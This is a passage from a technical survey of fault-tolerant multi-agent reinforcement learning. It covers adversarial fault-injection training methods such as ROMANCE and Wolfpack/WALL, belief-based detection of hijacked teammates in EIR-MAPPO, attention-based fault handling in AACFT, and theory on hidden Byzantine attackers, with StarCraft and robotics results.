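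The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. The running time depends on the sum of the team members' action counts instead of their product, which for eight agents with ten actions each means 80 instead of 100 million. The guarantee is still far from practical because the prescribed number of rounds grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^{12}$, which is $10^{24}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

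A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. In the matching game, suppose both healthy agents choose 0 and the faulty one chooses 1. The team scores 0, and neither healthy agent can improve this alone, because both have to match the faulty agent's choice. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the healthy agents could guarantee an expected score of 1/4 by each flipping their own coin. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) notes more generally that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for the team. MARTA's claim that no agent can improve the outcome alone is therefore a weak guarantee, even where it holds.

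### What a practitioner can infer

The operator can serve as a feasibility test when the task is small enough to tabulate. With $c=0$, its fixed point is the return of a team that sees everything and reacts instantly to each fault, so no real team can guarantee more. If this value is too low, for example because the remaining foragers can't lift the item, further training won't help and the team needs a spare member.

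How much the operator overestimates a real team depends on the fault. Teammates who can see a stuck actuator know what to expect after the first step. A uniformly random fault stays unpredictable but doesn't exploit the team's policy. In the matching game, two healthy agents that always choose 0 score 1/2 against a random fault, while agents that flip independent coins score only 1/4. Teams therefore have little reason to randomise against ordinary breakdowns.

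A hijacked teammate is different because its controller may learn to exploit fixed behaviour. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that randomness shared within a team and hidden from its opponents can help the team coordinate. Agents could share randomness by storing the same random seed before deployment. But the hijacked agent would also have the seed, and an opponent that reads it can predict every toss and keep the score at 0, which is worse than the team would do with independent coins.

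The switching cost can also support a guarantee, provided the designer measures it on the finished team. Let $L$ be the lowest value that any fault schedule can produce for the team's discounted return plus $c$ per faulty step. If a schedule causes $n$ faults on average, counted with the same discounting, then

$$\text{return}\ge L-c\,n.$$

In the single-state example with $c=1.5$, $L$ is 10, so the return after one fault on the first step is at least 8.5. The actual return is 9. $L$ is hard to find because a search that misses the worst schedule gives too high a value.

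None of the theorems shows that selective faults produce better teams than other schedules, so that has to be tested by experiment. A central controller's problem also has a unique value under random injection, because the faults are then part of the environment, and the same contraction argument works for an opponent that acts at every step.

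## Attacker populations and coordinated sequences of faults

A team that trains against a single attacker may learn to handle that attacker and little else. In StarCraft tests by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), QMIX teams trained against one learned attacker won 69% of battles under random faults, averaged over six maps, while teams with no adversarial training won 75%. Their paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, proposes ROMANCE, a method that instead trains a team against a changing population of attackers.

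Training against varied attackers doesn't help much if every attack hits one agent at a time and the attacks are unrelated. The healthy agents can then learn to help the attacked agent, and that help becomes a weak point. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that targets one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it. The paper's defence, WALL, trains agents against this attack.

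### How a ROMANCE attacker works

ROMANCE gives each attacker a fault budget. In one episode it may change at most $K$ individual actions:

$$\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_t^i\ne a_t^i]\le K,$$

where $a_t^i$ is the action agent $i$ intends at step $t$ and $\hat a_t^i$ is the one it executes. By this formula, a forced action that happens to match the intended one costs nothing. The pseudocode is stricter and deducts one unit for every strike.

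At each step, the attacker chooses one agent or none, as MARTA's Switcher does. The chosen agent must then take the action with the lowest value in its own value function $Q_i$. The program gets this action from the team's current network, so the attacker has to learn only which agent to attack and when.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the attacker's task is an ordinary single-agent learning problem as long as the team's policies stay fixed. The state is the game state plus the number of attacks left, the action is the choice of victim, and the reward is the negative of the team's reward. Standard Q-learning can therefore train the attacker.

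An attacker trained this way tends to use up its budget in the first few steps. To prevent this, ROMANCE penalises the attacker for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The best policy under this penalty is

$$v(i\mid s,k)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{Q(i)/\lambda},$$

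where $k$ is the remaining budget and $Q(i)$ is the attacker's value for choosing victim $i$, or for choosing nobody.

The published settings give the reference policy a 5% chance of attacking and set $\lambda=0.04$. In a team of five, the reference policy therefore strikes each agent with probability 1% and waits with probability 95%. If striking any agent has the same value as waiting, the attacker strikes 5% of the time. Striking a particular agent becomes as likely as waiting when its value is higher by $0.04\ln 95\approx 0.18$. At an advantage of 0.3, the attacker strikes that agent about 95% of the time. The penalty thus works much like a switching cost of 0.18 per strike, and it too needs rescaling when the rewards change. In tests on all six maps, attackers trained with this penalty did more damage than those trained without it.

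### Making the attackers differ

A population is of little use if all its members attack in the same way. ROMANCE therefore rewards differences between them, which it measures by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p}D_{\text{KL}}\big(v_j\,\Vert\,\bar v\big).$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of attackers, $v_j$ is attacker $j$'s distribution over victims in a given state, and $\bar v$ is the average of these distributions. For two attackers, the divergence is 0 if they always pick the same victim and $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ if one always hits the healer and the other always hits a tank. ROMANCE averages the divergence only over states in which at least one attacker strikes, since in most other states all of them are waiting. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the divergence counts relative to the damage each attacker does. On one map, setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 0.01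 gave less robust teams than larger values did, and the choice among larger values made little difference.

All the attackers force the victim's lowest-valued action, so they differ only in which agent they attack and when. A team trained with ROMANCE therefore encounters stuck or random controls only when they happen to produce that action.

ROMANCE also keeps an archive of up to 15 attackers from earlier in training, so that the team doesn't forget how to handle them. Each round of training, which Yuan and colleagues call a generation, goes as follows.

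1. The program picks four attackers from the archive, favouring those that reduce the team's return most.
2. It trains these four for several updates while the team's policies stay fixed.
3. It trains the team for several updates against the four attackers, which now stay fixed.
4. It compares each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the new attacker joins. Otherwise the program keeps one of the two at random.

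When the archive is full, each new attacker replaces the oldest one, even if the oldest is the most damaging. Four candidates per generation could replace all 15 members within four generations if every candidate were different enough to be added. The archive therefore retains attackers for long only when most candidates resemble existing members.

### ROMANCE's results in StarCraft

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with ordinary QMIX, QMIX with random faults, and two older adversarial methods, RARL and RAP. RARL, by Pinto and colleagues, trains against a single opponent. RAP draws its opponent uniformly from a population but does nothing to keep the population varied. Budgets ranged from 4 to 8 altered actions per episode, and every result is an average over five training runs.

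Without faults, ROMANCE won an average of 96% of battles across the six maps, about the same as ordinary QMIX (95%). RARL won 87%, which fits the concern that worst-case training makes a team too cautious.

The hardest test used new attackers from separate runs of ROMANCE's own attacker training. Against these, average win rates were 32% for ordinary QMIX, 53% for training with random faults, 58% for RARL, 70% for RAP and 83% for ROMANCE. The attackers were new to every team, but they came from the family that ROMANCE had trained against. In tests with random faults, which favour neither population method, ROMANCE led RAP by only 3 percentage points, compared with 13 here.

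On the MMM map, the team has a Medivac that heals other units, two sturdy Marauders and seven Marines. When an attack draws a Marauder away from the group, an ordinary QMIX team keeps attacking and suffers heavy losses. The ROMANCE team retreats and waits for the Marauder to return. When an attack stops the Medivac from healing, the ROMANCE team's healthy units move forward to replace a dying Marine. These examples come from selected battles, so they illustrate the learned strategy but do not show how often it works.

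ROMANCE wins less often when attackers can alter more actions than they could in training. On the map 2s3z, teams trained against a budget of 8 altered actions per episode won 82% of battles when the test budget was also 8, 67% when it was 10, 49% when it was 12 and 41% when it was 14. Ordinary QMIX's win rate fell from 27% to 3% over the same range. Training with a larger budget helped only up to a point. With a test budget of 8, teams trained with budgets of 6, 9 and 10 won 72%, 84% and 80% of battles.

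Population size also affected the win rate. On this map, it was 66% with two attackers per generation, barely above RAP's 64%, and 82% with four. A fifth or sixth attacker brought no further gain. Shrinking the archive from 15 places to 11 lowered the win rate to 71%. Some of these averages come from training runs with very different results, so the exact best sizes are uncertain, but two attackers appear to be too few.

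These results are several years old, and better defences now exist. The results are still the clearest demonstration that training against one learned opponent can leave a team less prepared for ordinary random faults than training without an opponent.

### Attacking the helpers

The Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues first picks an agent $i$ at random and, for one step, forces it to take the action that lowers the team's value $Q^{\text{tot}}$ most. ROMANCE uses the victim's own value instead, but with QMIX and VDN both rules normally select the same action, because their $Q^{\text{tot}}$ never falls when an agent's value rises. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which agents to attack and when.

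Next, the attack predicts which teammates will respond. It computes how much value the first strike destroyed,

$$\Delta Q^{\text{tot}}=Q^{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})-Q^{\text{tot}}(s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the intended joint action and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ the executed one. It then takes one imaginary learning step that would reduce this loss and looks at how each teammate's values would change:

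$$\tilde Q^{j}=Q^{j}-\alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\frac{\partial\,\Delta Q^{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q^{j}}.$$

The imaginary step does not change the real networks. A softmax turns each teammate's values before and after the step into probabilities, and the KL divergence measures the shift. A change from 50:50 to 60:40 between two actions gives a divergence of 0.020, while a change from 90:10 to 91:9 gives 0.0006. The $m$ teammates with the largest divergences count as the helpers.

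This formula can't rank teammates under VDN if we read it as an ordinary derivative. VDN adds up the agents' values, so a teammate whose action hasn't changed contributes the same amount to both terms of $\Delta Q^{\text{tot}}$ and cancels out. An attack on VDN could instead use only the term with the executed action. The problem is less severe with QMIX, because the mixing network can give a teammate a different weight after the strike.

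For the following $t_{\text{WP}}$ steps, the attack forces every helper to take its worst action. The first victim is free to act again during this time. With $K_{\text{WP}}$ such attacks in an episode, the total number of attack steps is

$$K=K_{\text{WP}}\times(t_{\text{WP}}+1).$$

Two attacks with three follow-up steps each give $2\times(3+1)=8$.

In one battle on MMM, the victim's survival depends on which of its teammates are also attacked. The attack makes the victim, agent 8, walk forward into enemy fire. A simpler rule also attacks the four teammates nearest to agent 8, which are agents 3, 4, 7 and 9. Agent 8 survives because agent 10 can still heal it and agent 2 can still shield it. The value-based rule instead attacks agents 2 and 10, along with two agents that are shooting at the victim's attackers, and agent 8 dies.

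Independent breakdowns would seldom follow this pattern, since one agent's failure doesn't make a teammate's valve jam. But failures can spread when agents share a load. If one of several robots carrying a beam drops its end, the others' motors have to work harder and may overheat. Wolfpack is a plausible model for such a chain of failures, though its faults are much briefer than a motor burnout would be.

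### Timing the first strike

Wolfpack chooses its starting moment by forecasting how much damage the whole sequence would do. The score for a start at step $t$ is the sum of the value losses over all its steps:

$$\Delta Q_t^{\text{WP}}=\sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{\text{WP}}}\Delta Q_l^{\text{tot}}.$$

Measuring the losses from an attack directly would require playing it out from every step. Lee and colleagues instead train a Transformer, a neural network for sequences, to predict future states and observations from past episodes. They then apply the attack to the predicted states and add up the losses.

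It does this for the current step and the 19 after it, then attacks now with probability

$$P_t=\frac{e^{\Delta Q_t^{\text{WP}}/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}e^{\Delta Q_l^{\text{WP}}/T}}.$$

Suppose an attack now would destroy 2 points of value and an attack at any other step in the forecast would destroy 1. With the published temperature $T=0.5$, the attack starts now with probability 28%. The probability rises to 99.9% at $T=0.1$ and falls to 5.5% at $T=10$, just above the 5% that a random choice would give. The forecast then moves forward by one step and the program decides again.

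Unlike the gap rule from attacks on single game-playing agents, the forecast includes harm that builds up over four steps. But it still depends on the team's value estimates, which are least reliable for actions the team rarely takes, and the worst action is usually one of these. *SAJA*, a study of attacks on both agents' observations and their actions, addresses this weakness by also rewarding a disturbance for moving the action far from the intended one. A fault injector could do the same early in training, while the value estimates are still poor.

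### What WALL gains

The table shows average win rates in percent over six StarCraft maps, with five training runs per result. Lee and colleagues started every method from a QMIX team trained normally for one million steps, then trained the team for three million more under that method's own kind of disturbance. WALL is ordinary QMIX, VDN or the related algorithm QPLEX, trained under the Wolfpack attack. ERNIE is the regularisation method from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. ROMANCE's procedure generated the attackers in the fourth column.

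| Training | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random faults | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL had the highest win rate in every column, including the two with attacks it hadn't trained against. Its training also didn't lower its win rate when there was no attack. ROMANCE did well against its own attackers but won only 59% of battles under Wolfpack, slightly less than the team trained with random faults. Training against a varied population of attackers that strike one agent at a time evidently doesn't prepare a team for several failures at once. Results were similar with VDN and QPLEX, where WALL won 91% and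 93% of battles under Wolfpack and ROMANCE won 58% and 51%.

Lee and colleagues gave every attack the same $K$, but the comparison is still uneven because their $K$ counts steps, while ROMANCE's counts altered actions. On MMM, each Wolfpack sequence hits one agent once and four helpers three times each, so two sequences can alter 26 actions. ROMANCE's attackers hit one agent per step, so they can alter only 8 with the same $K$.

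The counts match on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where Wolfpack attacks one helper. On 3m, Wolfpack was clearly stronger: ordinary QMIX won 31% of battles against it and 67% against ROMANCE's attackers. On 3s_vs_3z, Wolfpack was weaker, as QMIX won 84% of battles against it and 72% against ROMANCE's attackers. Wolfpack's largest advantages came on MMM and 8m, where it attacks three or four helpers at once. Part of its strength therefore comes from disabling more agents, and the average gap overstates the effect of coordination alone.

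WALL's training also included more disturbance. On MMM it used four sequences per episode, or up to 52 altered actions, while ROMANCE's published budget for that map is 8. Lee and colleagues tuned the number of attacks for WALL but used the original settings for the other methods. The amount of disturbance can't explain all of the difference in results, though. On 3m, WALL trained with up to 8 altered actions and ROMANCE's published budget is 4, yet under the Wolfpack attack WALL won 91% of battles and ROMANCE won 35%.

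Absolute win rates also vary between papers. On 2s3z with a budget of 8, ordinary QMIX won 27% of battles against ROMANCE's attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but 54% when Lee and colleagues repeated them. Comparing win rates between the two papers is therefore not very informative.

### What to choose and what to leave to chance

Lee and colleagues tested WALL's parts on 8m and MMM by replacing one part at a time and measuring how well the resulting team withstood the full Wolfpack attack. These tests are better evidence for coordination than the comparison with other methods because the replacements keep the attack's basic form.

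Picking the helpers by their value shifts produced more robust teams than picking the nearest teammates. Forecasting when to start the attack worked better than starting at random with the same total number of attacks. Choosing both the helpers and the starting time at random was clearly worse than the full method. On these two maps, then, which agents are attacked and when matters as well as how many actions are changed.

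The choice of the first victim was an exception. Selecting the agent whose failure would lower the team's value most made the attack slightly stronger on MMM, but teams trained against it were less robust than teams whose first victim was chosen at random. Lee and colleagues attribute this to random choice exposing the team to failures of every member. The result supports choosing the faulty agent at random in some episodes as a remedy for a fixated Switcher.

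Other settings worked best at intermediate values. At a very low temperature, the attack struck only at a few moments, and the team did worse against varied attacks. At a very high temperature, it rarely struck at critical moments. Attacking three helpers worked best on 8m, where the team has eight units, because attacking four left too few healthy agents to learn a defence. Three follow-up steps were best on both maps. The best number of sequences in training was two on 8m and four on MMM, so a designer can't just copy this number from one task to another.

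In the highway-merging system of *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, each fault gives one of four cars a false reading of a neighbour's position and speed. The simulator picks both cars at random, and a trained fault injector chooses only the size and direction of the errors, within a fixed limit. The injector therefore can't concentrate on one weak car, as a Switcher might, and every pair of cars gets some training.

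Faults did much more harm when the fault injector learned the size of the error. For cars trained only with random errors, the average reward fell from $-0.14$ under random errors to $-5.72$ under learned ones. The collision rate rose only from 12.9% to 13.3%, so checking for crashes alone would have missed most of the extra harm. Much of it came from delay, because a car brakes when a neighbour seems closer and slower than it is, and the cars behind it brake in turn.

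When the cars trained with the fault injector from the start, their reward under its faults was $-0.38$, compared with 0.30 for a system without faults. New injectors trained against the finished policies reduced performance only slightly, although that test used the best of six training runs. The same division would suit actuator faults. In a team of robots, chance could pick which robot's motor weakens, while a learned injector picks how severely.

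Among the 2026 methods, MARTA uses its Switcher to choose which agent to attack and when. The interaction-breaking framework is closer to Wolfpack because its attacks target coordination between groups of agents.

### Computing cost and narrow training

Simulation is the largest part of ROMANCE's computation. The program doesn't update the team on the episodes it collects while training attackers, so if both sides get equally many rounds, half of the simulated play goes to the attackers. The attackers are small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Checking four new attackers against a full archive takes about 60 comparisons per generation, each over a sample of states, and Yuan and colleagues ran 800 generations.

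WALL has no attacker policies to train, so every episode can update the team. It needs extra computation for forecasting, because during training the Transformer has to predict several steps ahead for many possible attack start times. To save time in testing, Lee and colleagues trained a second Transformer that predicts the value loss directly from past states. Both Transformers are small, with a single layer, and a simpler recurrent network could replace them. Starting the attack at random while keeping the rule for choosing helpers avoids forecasting altogether, but makes the team somewhat less robust.

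Tuning may take more computation than either network. Lee and colleagues considered four values each for the number of sequences, their length and the temperature. A full search over these would take 64 training runs for every map, even with the number of helpers fixed. ROMANCE has its own settings for the budget, the population, the archive and the two penalty weights. The highway system needs less computation because it adds only one pair of networks, for the injector, and chooses the cars at random.

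Training against a population of attackers reduces the risk of fitting the team to one opponent, but not to one kind of fault. ROMANCE's attackers all force the worst action on a single agent, and its results under Wolfpack show what can happen when faults do not follow this pattern. Similarly, several defences built for disturbed observations alone or disturbed actions alone did not withstand the combined attack in *SAJA*.

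WALL has so far shown less of this weakness, with nearly equal win rates against all three kinds of attack, but all of those attacks consist of a few short disturbances in a StarCraft battle. Each Wolfpack sequence disables a helper for only three steps, so WALL's training doesn't include a teammate that stays broken for the rest of the episode. A designer who expects lasting failures could let some sequences continue until the episode ends, and use random single faults in other episodes so that the team doesn't learn to expect a second fault after every first one.

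## Training healthy agents to recognise a faulty teammate

Whatever the fault schedule, a healthy agent's best response to a failed teammate is often the wrong response to a working one. In the earlier lifting example, two robots that lift together earn 10 if both are working and 0 otherwise, while acting separately earns them 6. A robot that can't tell whether its partner is working has to make the same choice in both cases, so it learns whichever choice earns more on average.

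The benefit of recognising a failed teammate depends on the fault rate. At the 5% rate used earlier, it adds only 0.3 to the robots' average return. At 40%, robots that can't recognise a failure average 6 whichever option they choose, while robots that can average 8.4. At 90%, the averages are 6 without recognition and 6.4 with it. Recognition helps most when the fault rate is close to 40%, where the best fixed choice changes.

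### Updating a belief

A robot can often infer a failure from what its partner does. Let $b$ be its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to the partner being faulty. After it sees the partner take action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'=\frac{b\,P(a\mid\text{faulty})}{b\,P(a\mid\text{faulty})+(1-b)\,P(a\mid\text{working})}.$$

Suppose $b=0.1$, and the partner takes an action that a working robot takes 5% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. The belief that the partner is faulty rises to $0.05/(0.05+0.045)$, or 0.53. A second such action raises it to 0.92. If the partner had not taken this action the first time, the belief would have fallen to 0.055.

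The figure of 0.92 is correct only if the two actions are independent once we know whether the robot is faulty. For example, if a car brakes twice for an obstacle its teammates can't see, the second braking gives them little new evidence about whether it is faulty. If they treat the two actions as independent evidence, they become too confident that the car is faulty.

Giving up on a working partner loses 4 points and lifting with a failed one loses 6, so the robots should stop lifting when their belief that the partner has failed passes 0.4. One suspicious action is enough to pass that threshold here, though the robots will sometimes be wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses this trade-off between opportunity and risk in games where a player acts on possibly wrong beliefs about others.

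### Policies that act on a belief

Li, Guo and colleagues based their method, EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO), on this kind of inference. Each agent has a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if the agent works and 1 if an adversary controls it. The types are drawn at the start of each episode and stay fixed throughout. At most one agent is adversarial, and the adversary replaces all of that agent's actions.

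The name comes from a distinction in game theory. An ex ante policy is optimal on average over the prior $p(\theta)$, the probabilities of the types before the episode starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. An ex interim policy is optimal given the current belief, so it replaces the prior with the probabilities after the history $H$:

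$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

A simple matrix game shows what the belief can add. Two agents choose between two actions for 100 rounds. In one state they earn a point by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. Agents that follow a fixed convention earn 100 points together, but an adversary that knows the convention can reduce their score to 0. Agents that choose at random earn 50 on average, with or without an adversary.

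If half of all episodes contain an adversary, both policies average 50, and no other policy that ignores the history does better. Agents that start with the convention and switch to random choices after a failed round earn about 100 with a working partner and 50 with an adversary, for an average of about 75.

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary, whatever the true types are. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth, which requires every type to have a non-zero prior probability and faulty agents to behave differently from working ones. The second condition may not hold if a hijacked agent imitates a working one for most of an episode and attacks only once. The result also does not cover the early steps, when the belief is still close to the prior.

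The two kinds of policy differ less in practice than in their definitions. A policy with memory that maximises average return from the start of the episode can learn to respond differently to different histories without computing a belief. The ex ante definition rules this out because it keeps the original prior even after the history has revealed the faulty agent.

### How EIR-MAPPO trains

Bayes' rule requires the action probabilities of the other agents, which a deployed agent doesn't have. EIR-MAPPO therefore approximates the belief with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with memory that reads the agent's observations. The simulator knows the true types, so training can correct the network directly. If the network gives a teammate probability $p$ of being adversarial, its loss is

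$$-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p).$$

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. With probability 0.5, no agent is adversarial. Otherwise the program picks one at random.
2. At each step, every agent updates its belief and chooses an action from its observations and that belief. The adversary's action replaces the choice of the agent it controls.
3. After each round, the program updates the adversary. After every fifth round, or every tenth in the matrix game, it also updates the team's policies, the critic and the belief network.

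The update for agent $i$'s own policy follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\theta^i)\,\nabla\log\pi^i(a^i\mid H^i,b^i)\,Q^i(s,\bar{\mathbf{a}},b^i)\Big],$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the executed joint action. The factor $1-\theta^i$ is a mask that removes the update when the adversary controls agent $i$, because the agent's own policy didn't choose the executed action. The adversary's gradient has the opposite sign and the factor $\theta^i$, so it learns only from the agent it controls.

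Updating the adversary more often keeps it close to its best reply to the current team. The convergence proof requires a two-timescale scheme, in which the adversary's learning rate is much higher than the team's. In the matrix game, however, the adversary's learning could be unstable even at a rate of 0.0005, so Li, Guo and colleagues used equal rates and gave the adversary more rounds instead. As a result, 80% to 90% of the rounds don't improve the team's policies. The convergence guarantee is also limited because it assumes that a globally stable equilibrium exists.

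The belief network learns the probabilities of the training mix, in which half the episodes contain an adversary. If only 1% of episodes in deployment do, the network will greatly overestimate the chance that a teammate is adversarial. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training, but the correct odds in deployment are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Such a difference between the faults in training and those in deployment is called train-test shift. A designer can correct for it here by rescaling the odds before the policy uses them, provided faulty agents behave the same way in both settings.

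### What EIR-MAPPO achieved

The experiments used the matrix game, a foraging task with four agents on a 12×12 grid, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. Li, Guo and colleagues trained each team, froze it, and then trained a new adversary to control each of its members in turn. They used five training seeds, so each four-agent environment had 20 attacks.

Under attack, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible return in all three environments (50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). It also did about as well as a version that received the true types as an input, so having to infer the types reduced its return very little. Without an attack, it matched ordinary MAPPO.

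EIR-MAPPO's advantage was smaller over a wider range of disturbances, including random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other teams. Its average reward was 5.81% higher than the baselines' in the matrix game, 5.88% higher in foraging and 25.45% higher in StarCraft.

Selected battles show how a faulty marine can mislead its teammates. In the MADDPG and M3DDPG teams, it walked away and drew two marines after it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. In a team trained without beliefs, two half-healthy marines retreated when the faulty one advanced, apparently responding as if it were coming to help. A weaker marine was left exposed and died. The EIR-MAPPO team kept its formation, and its weak marines fell back while a healthy one shielded them.

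These results are good evidence that a team can cope with one hostile member for a whole episode, but they don't show how much the belief itself helps. According to the published settings, only the belief network is recurrent, and the policies have no memory of their own. The ex ante baseline has no belief network, so it appears to act without memory. A recurrent policy trained against the same adversary would be a better comparison because it would separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of estimating types.

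The tasks also limit the harm a faulty agent can do. Three marines can still beat three enemies, and the faulty marine can't shoot its teammates. In foraging, Li, Guo and colleagues turned off collisions, so a faulty agent couldn't block the others.

### Faults that end too soon or start too late

A belief is useful only if the fault is still there when the healthy agents act on it. Let $q$ again be the termination probability of a fault, and $u$ the probability that a new one starts on a healthy step. A belief $b$ about the current step then implies a belief for the next step of

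$$b_{\text{next}}=(1-q)\,b+u\,(1-b).$$

The table shows the belief that a teammate will be faulty on the next step. It uses the same probabilities as before, with the teammate faulty 10% of the time in the long run.

| How long faults last | After one suspicious action | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 53% | 92% |
| 20 steps on average | 50% | 86% |
| 2 steps on average | 29% | 41% |
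| Drawn independently at each step | 10% | 10% |

With lasting faults, the lifting robots should separate after one suspicious action. With faults that last two steps, they need to see two suspicious actions before separating, and by then the fault has often ended. With independent faults, a suspicious action doesn't help predict the next step, even when it clearly shows that something went wrong. The estimated probability of a fault at the next step stays at 10%, so the robots should keep lifting.

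Healthy agents can still prepare for brief faults by leaving room for them, for instance by keeping an extra cell between cars near a junction. To do this, they need to recognise a dangerous place rather than a faulty teammate. A schedule like that of Mguni and colleagues, which can move the fault to another agent within an episode, gives them more practice at recognising such places than at identifying a permanently faulty teammate.

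Assuming that a teammate's type is fixed causes a different problem when the teammate fails partway through an episode. In the example, ten normal actions lower the agent's belief that its teammate is faulty from 10% to about 0.02%. If the teammate then breaks down, it takes four suspicious actions in a row to raise that belief above 40%, or seven if the breakdown follows twenty normal actions. If the agent instead allows for new faults to start during the episode and last 20 steps on average, its belief stays near 1% during normal behaviour and passes 40% after only two suspicious actions.

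Li, Guo and colleagues call intermittent attacks a straightforward extension of their model, which is true of the belief update but not of their comparison of ex interim and ex ante policies. That comparison relies on the belief settling on types that never change. In practice, a designer should start some faults partway through training episodes and train the belief network on each agent's current status.

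### Giving the agents a fault signal

Shi and colleagues give the working agents an explicit signal, the "fault" status described above, so they can skip most of this inference. Their method, AACFT, trains the agents to use the signal well.

When an agent fails, the program replaces its observations in the critic's input with a number much larger than any normal value and sets its action to zero. The large number makes the fault obvious, but it also disrupts the training of an ordinary network. AACFT therefore adds attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. The weight that agent $i$'s critic gives to information about agent $j$ is

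$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{r}e^{q_i\cdot k_r}},$$

where the network computes the query $q_i$ from agent $i$'s information and the key $k_j$ from agent $j$'s. The weights add up to 1, so the critic can give a failed agent a weight near zero and rely on the rest.

The actors have their own attention because a failed teammate can still matter to them. In one chase task, the third agent carries resources that the second agent must recover if the third fails. The third agent's last position then stays in its teammates' input. After the failure, the second agent's attention moved entirely to that position, then moved back to the prey once the resources were recovered.

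AACFT also changes which stored experience the agents train on. Each actor has its own ranking of past steps by training loss, and the critics share another. The probability of drawing the step with rank $k$ is proportional to

$$(1/k)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the step with the largest loss is ten times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked tenth, while $\alpha=0$ gives uniform sampling. Weights on the loss gradually correct for the uneven sampling. An actor never trains on steps where its own agent was faulty. The mask in EIR-MAPPO has the same purpose.

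In one task, agents patrol an area and then pursue an attacker that has disabled one of them. During the first 40,000 episodes, the ranking made little difference to the mix of steps from before and after the fault. Later, as the agents mastered the patrol, it selected nearly 30% more steps from after the fault than uniform sampling would have. Without the ranking, AACFT learned no effective strategy in this task.

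In Shi and colleagues' tests, an ordinary MADDPG team of three agents chasing one prey completed 87.2% of its tasks without a fault, but only 38.2% when one agent failed at step 5. AACFT completed 78.9% with a fault at step 5, 77.0% at step 10 and 84.6% at step 25, compared with 84.1% without a fault. If both sets of figures come from the same chase task, AACFT recovers most of the loss caused by a fault, but lowers the completion rate by about 3 percentage points when nothing fails.

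The difference in performance between AACFT and ordinary MADDPG reflects the combined benefits of attention, sampling and training with faults. Tests that removed attention from either the actors or the critics are more informative, and the full method did better than both reduced versions in most cases. MADDPG teams that trained with faults came close to AACFT only in a task where agents had to divide landmarks among themselves. These comparisons used four training runs per method.

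The "fault" status and the special values already identify the failed agent, although Shi and colleagues describe the attention as detecting faults automatically. Their results show how well a team can adapt when it immediately receives a correct signal, but provide no evidence that it could recognise a failure from behaviour alone.

### Learning from an attacker that holds back

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study theoretically how well a team can do if it never finds out which agents are compromised. In their model, a central controller plans all the agents' actions, but an unknown, fixed group of agents sees the plan and can replace its own part. The controller observes the plan, the state and the reward, but not the replacements. Unlike EIR-MAPPO, it has no prior over which agents are compromised.

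They prove that these observations can't guarantee good worst-case performance if the attacker behaves mildly during learning. For example, a team might have a choice between a left and a right route, only one of which a compromised agent can sabotage. If the agent never does so while the controller is learning, both routes always earn the same reward, so the controller can't tell which one is vulnerable. Whatever the controller does, there is a version of the task in which it takes the vulnerable route at least half the time.

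Sun and Wang's learning method approaches the best return that any policy can guarantee, provided the attacker uses the most damaging attack against every policy the controller tries. Their bound on the average shortfall falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so halving the bound takes about four times as many episodes. The method never identifies the compromised agents. It requires central control, a fully visible state and a planning step for which they give no efficient algorithm, so it is far from a practical alternative to EIR-MAPPO.

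The negative result still matters for training in simulation, because a team exposed only to mild faults can seem safe when it is not. In simulation, the designer controls the attacker and can make it strong.

### When to add memory or a fault signal

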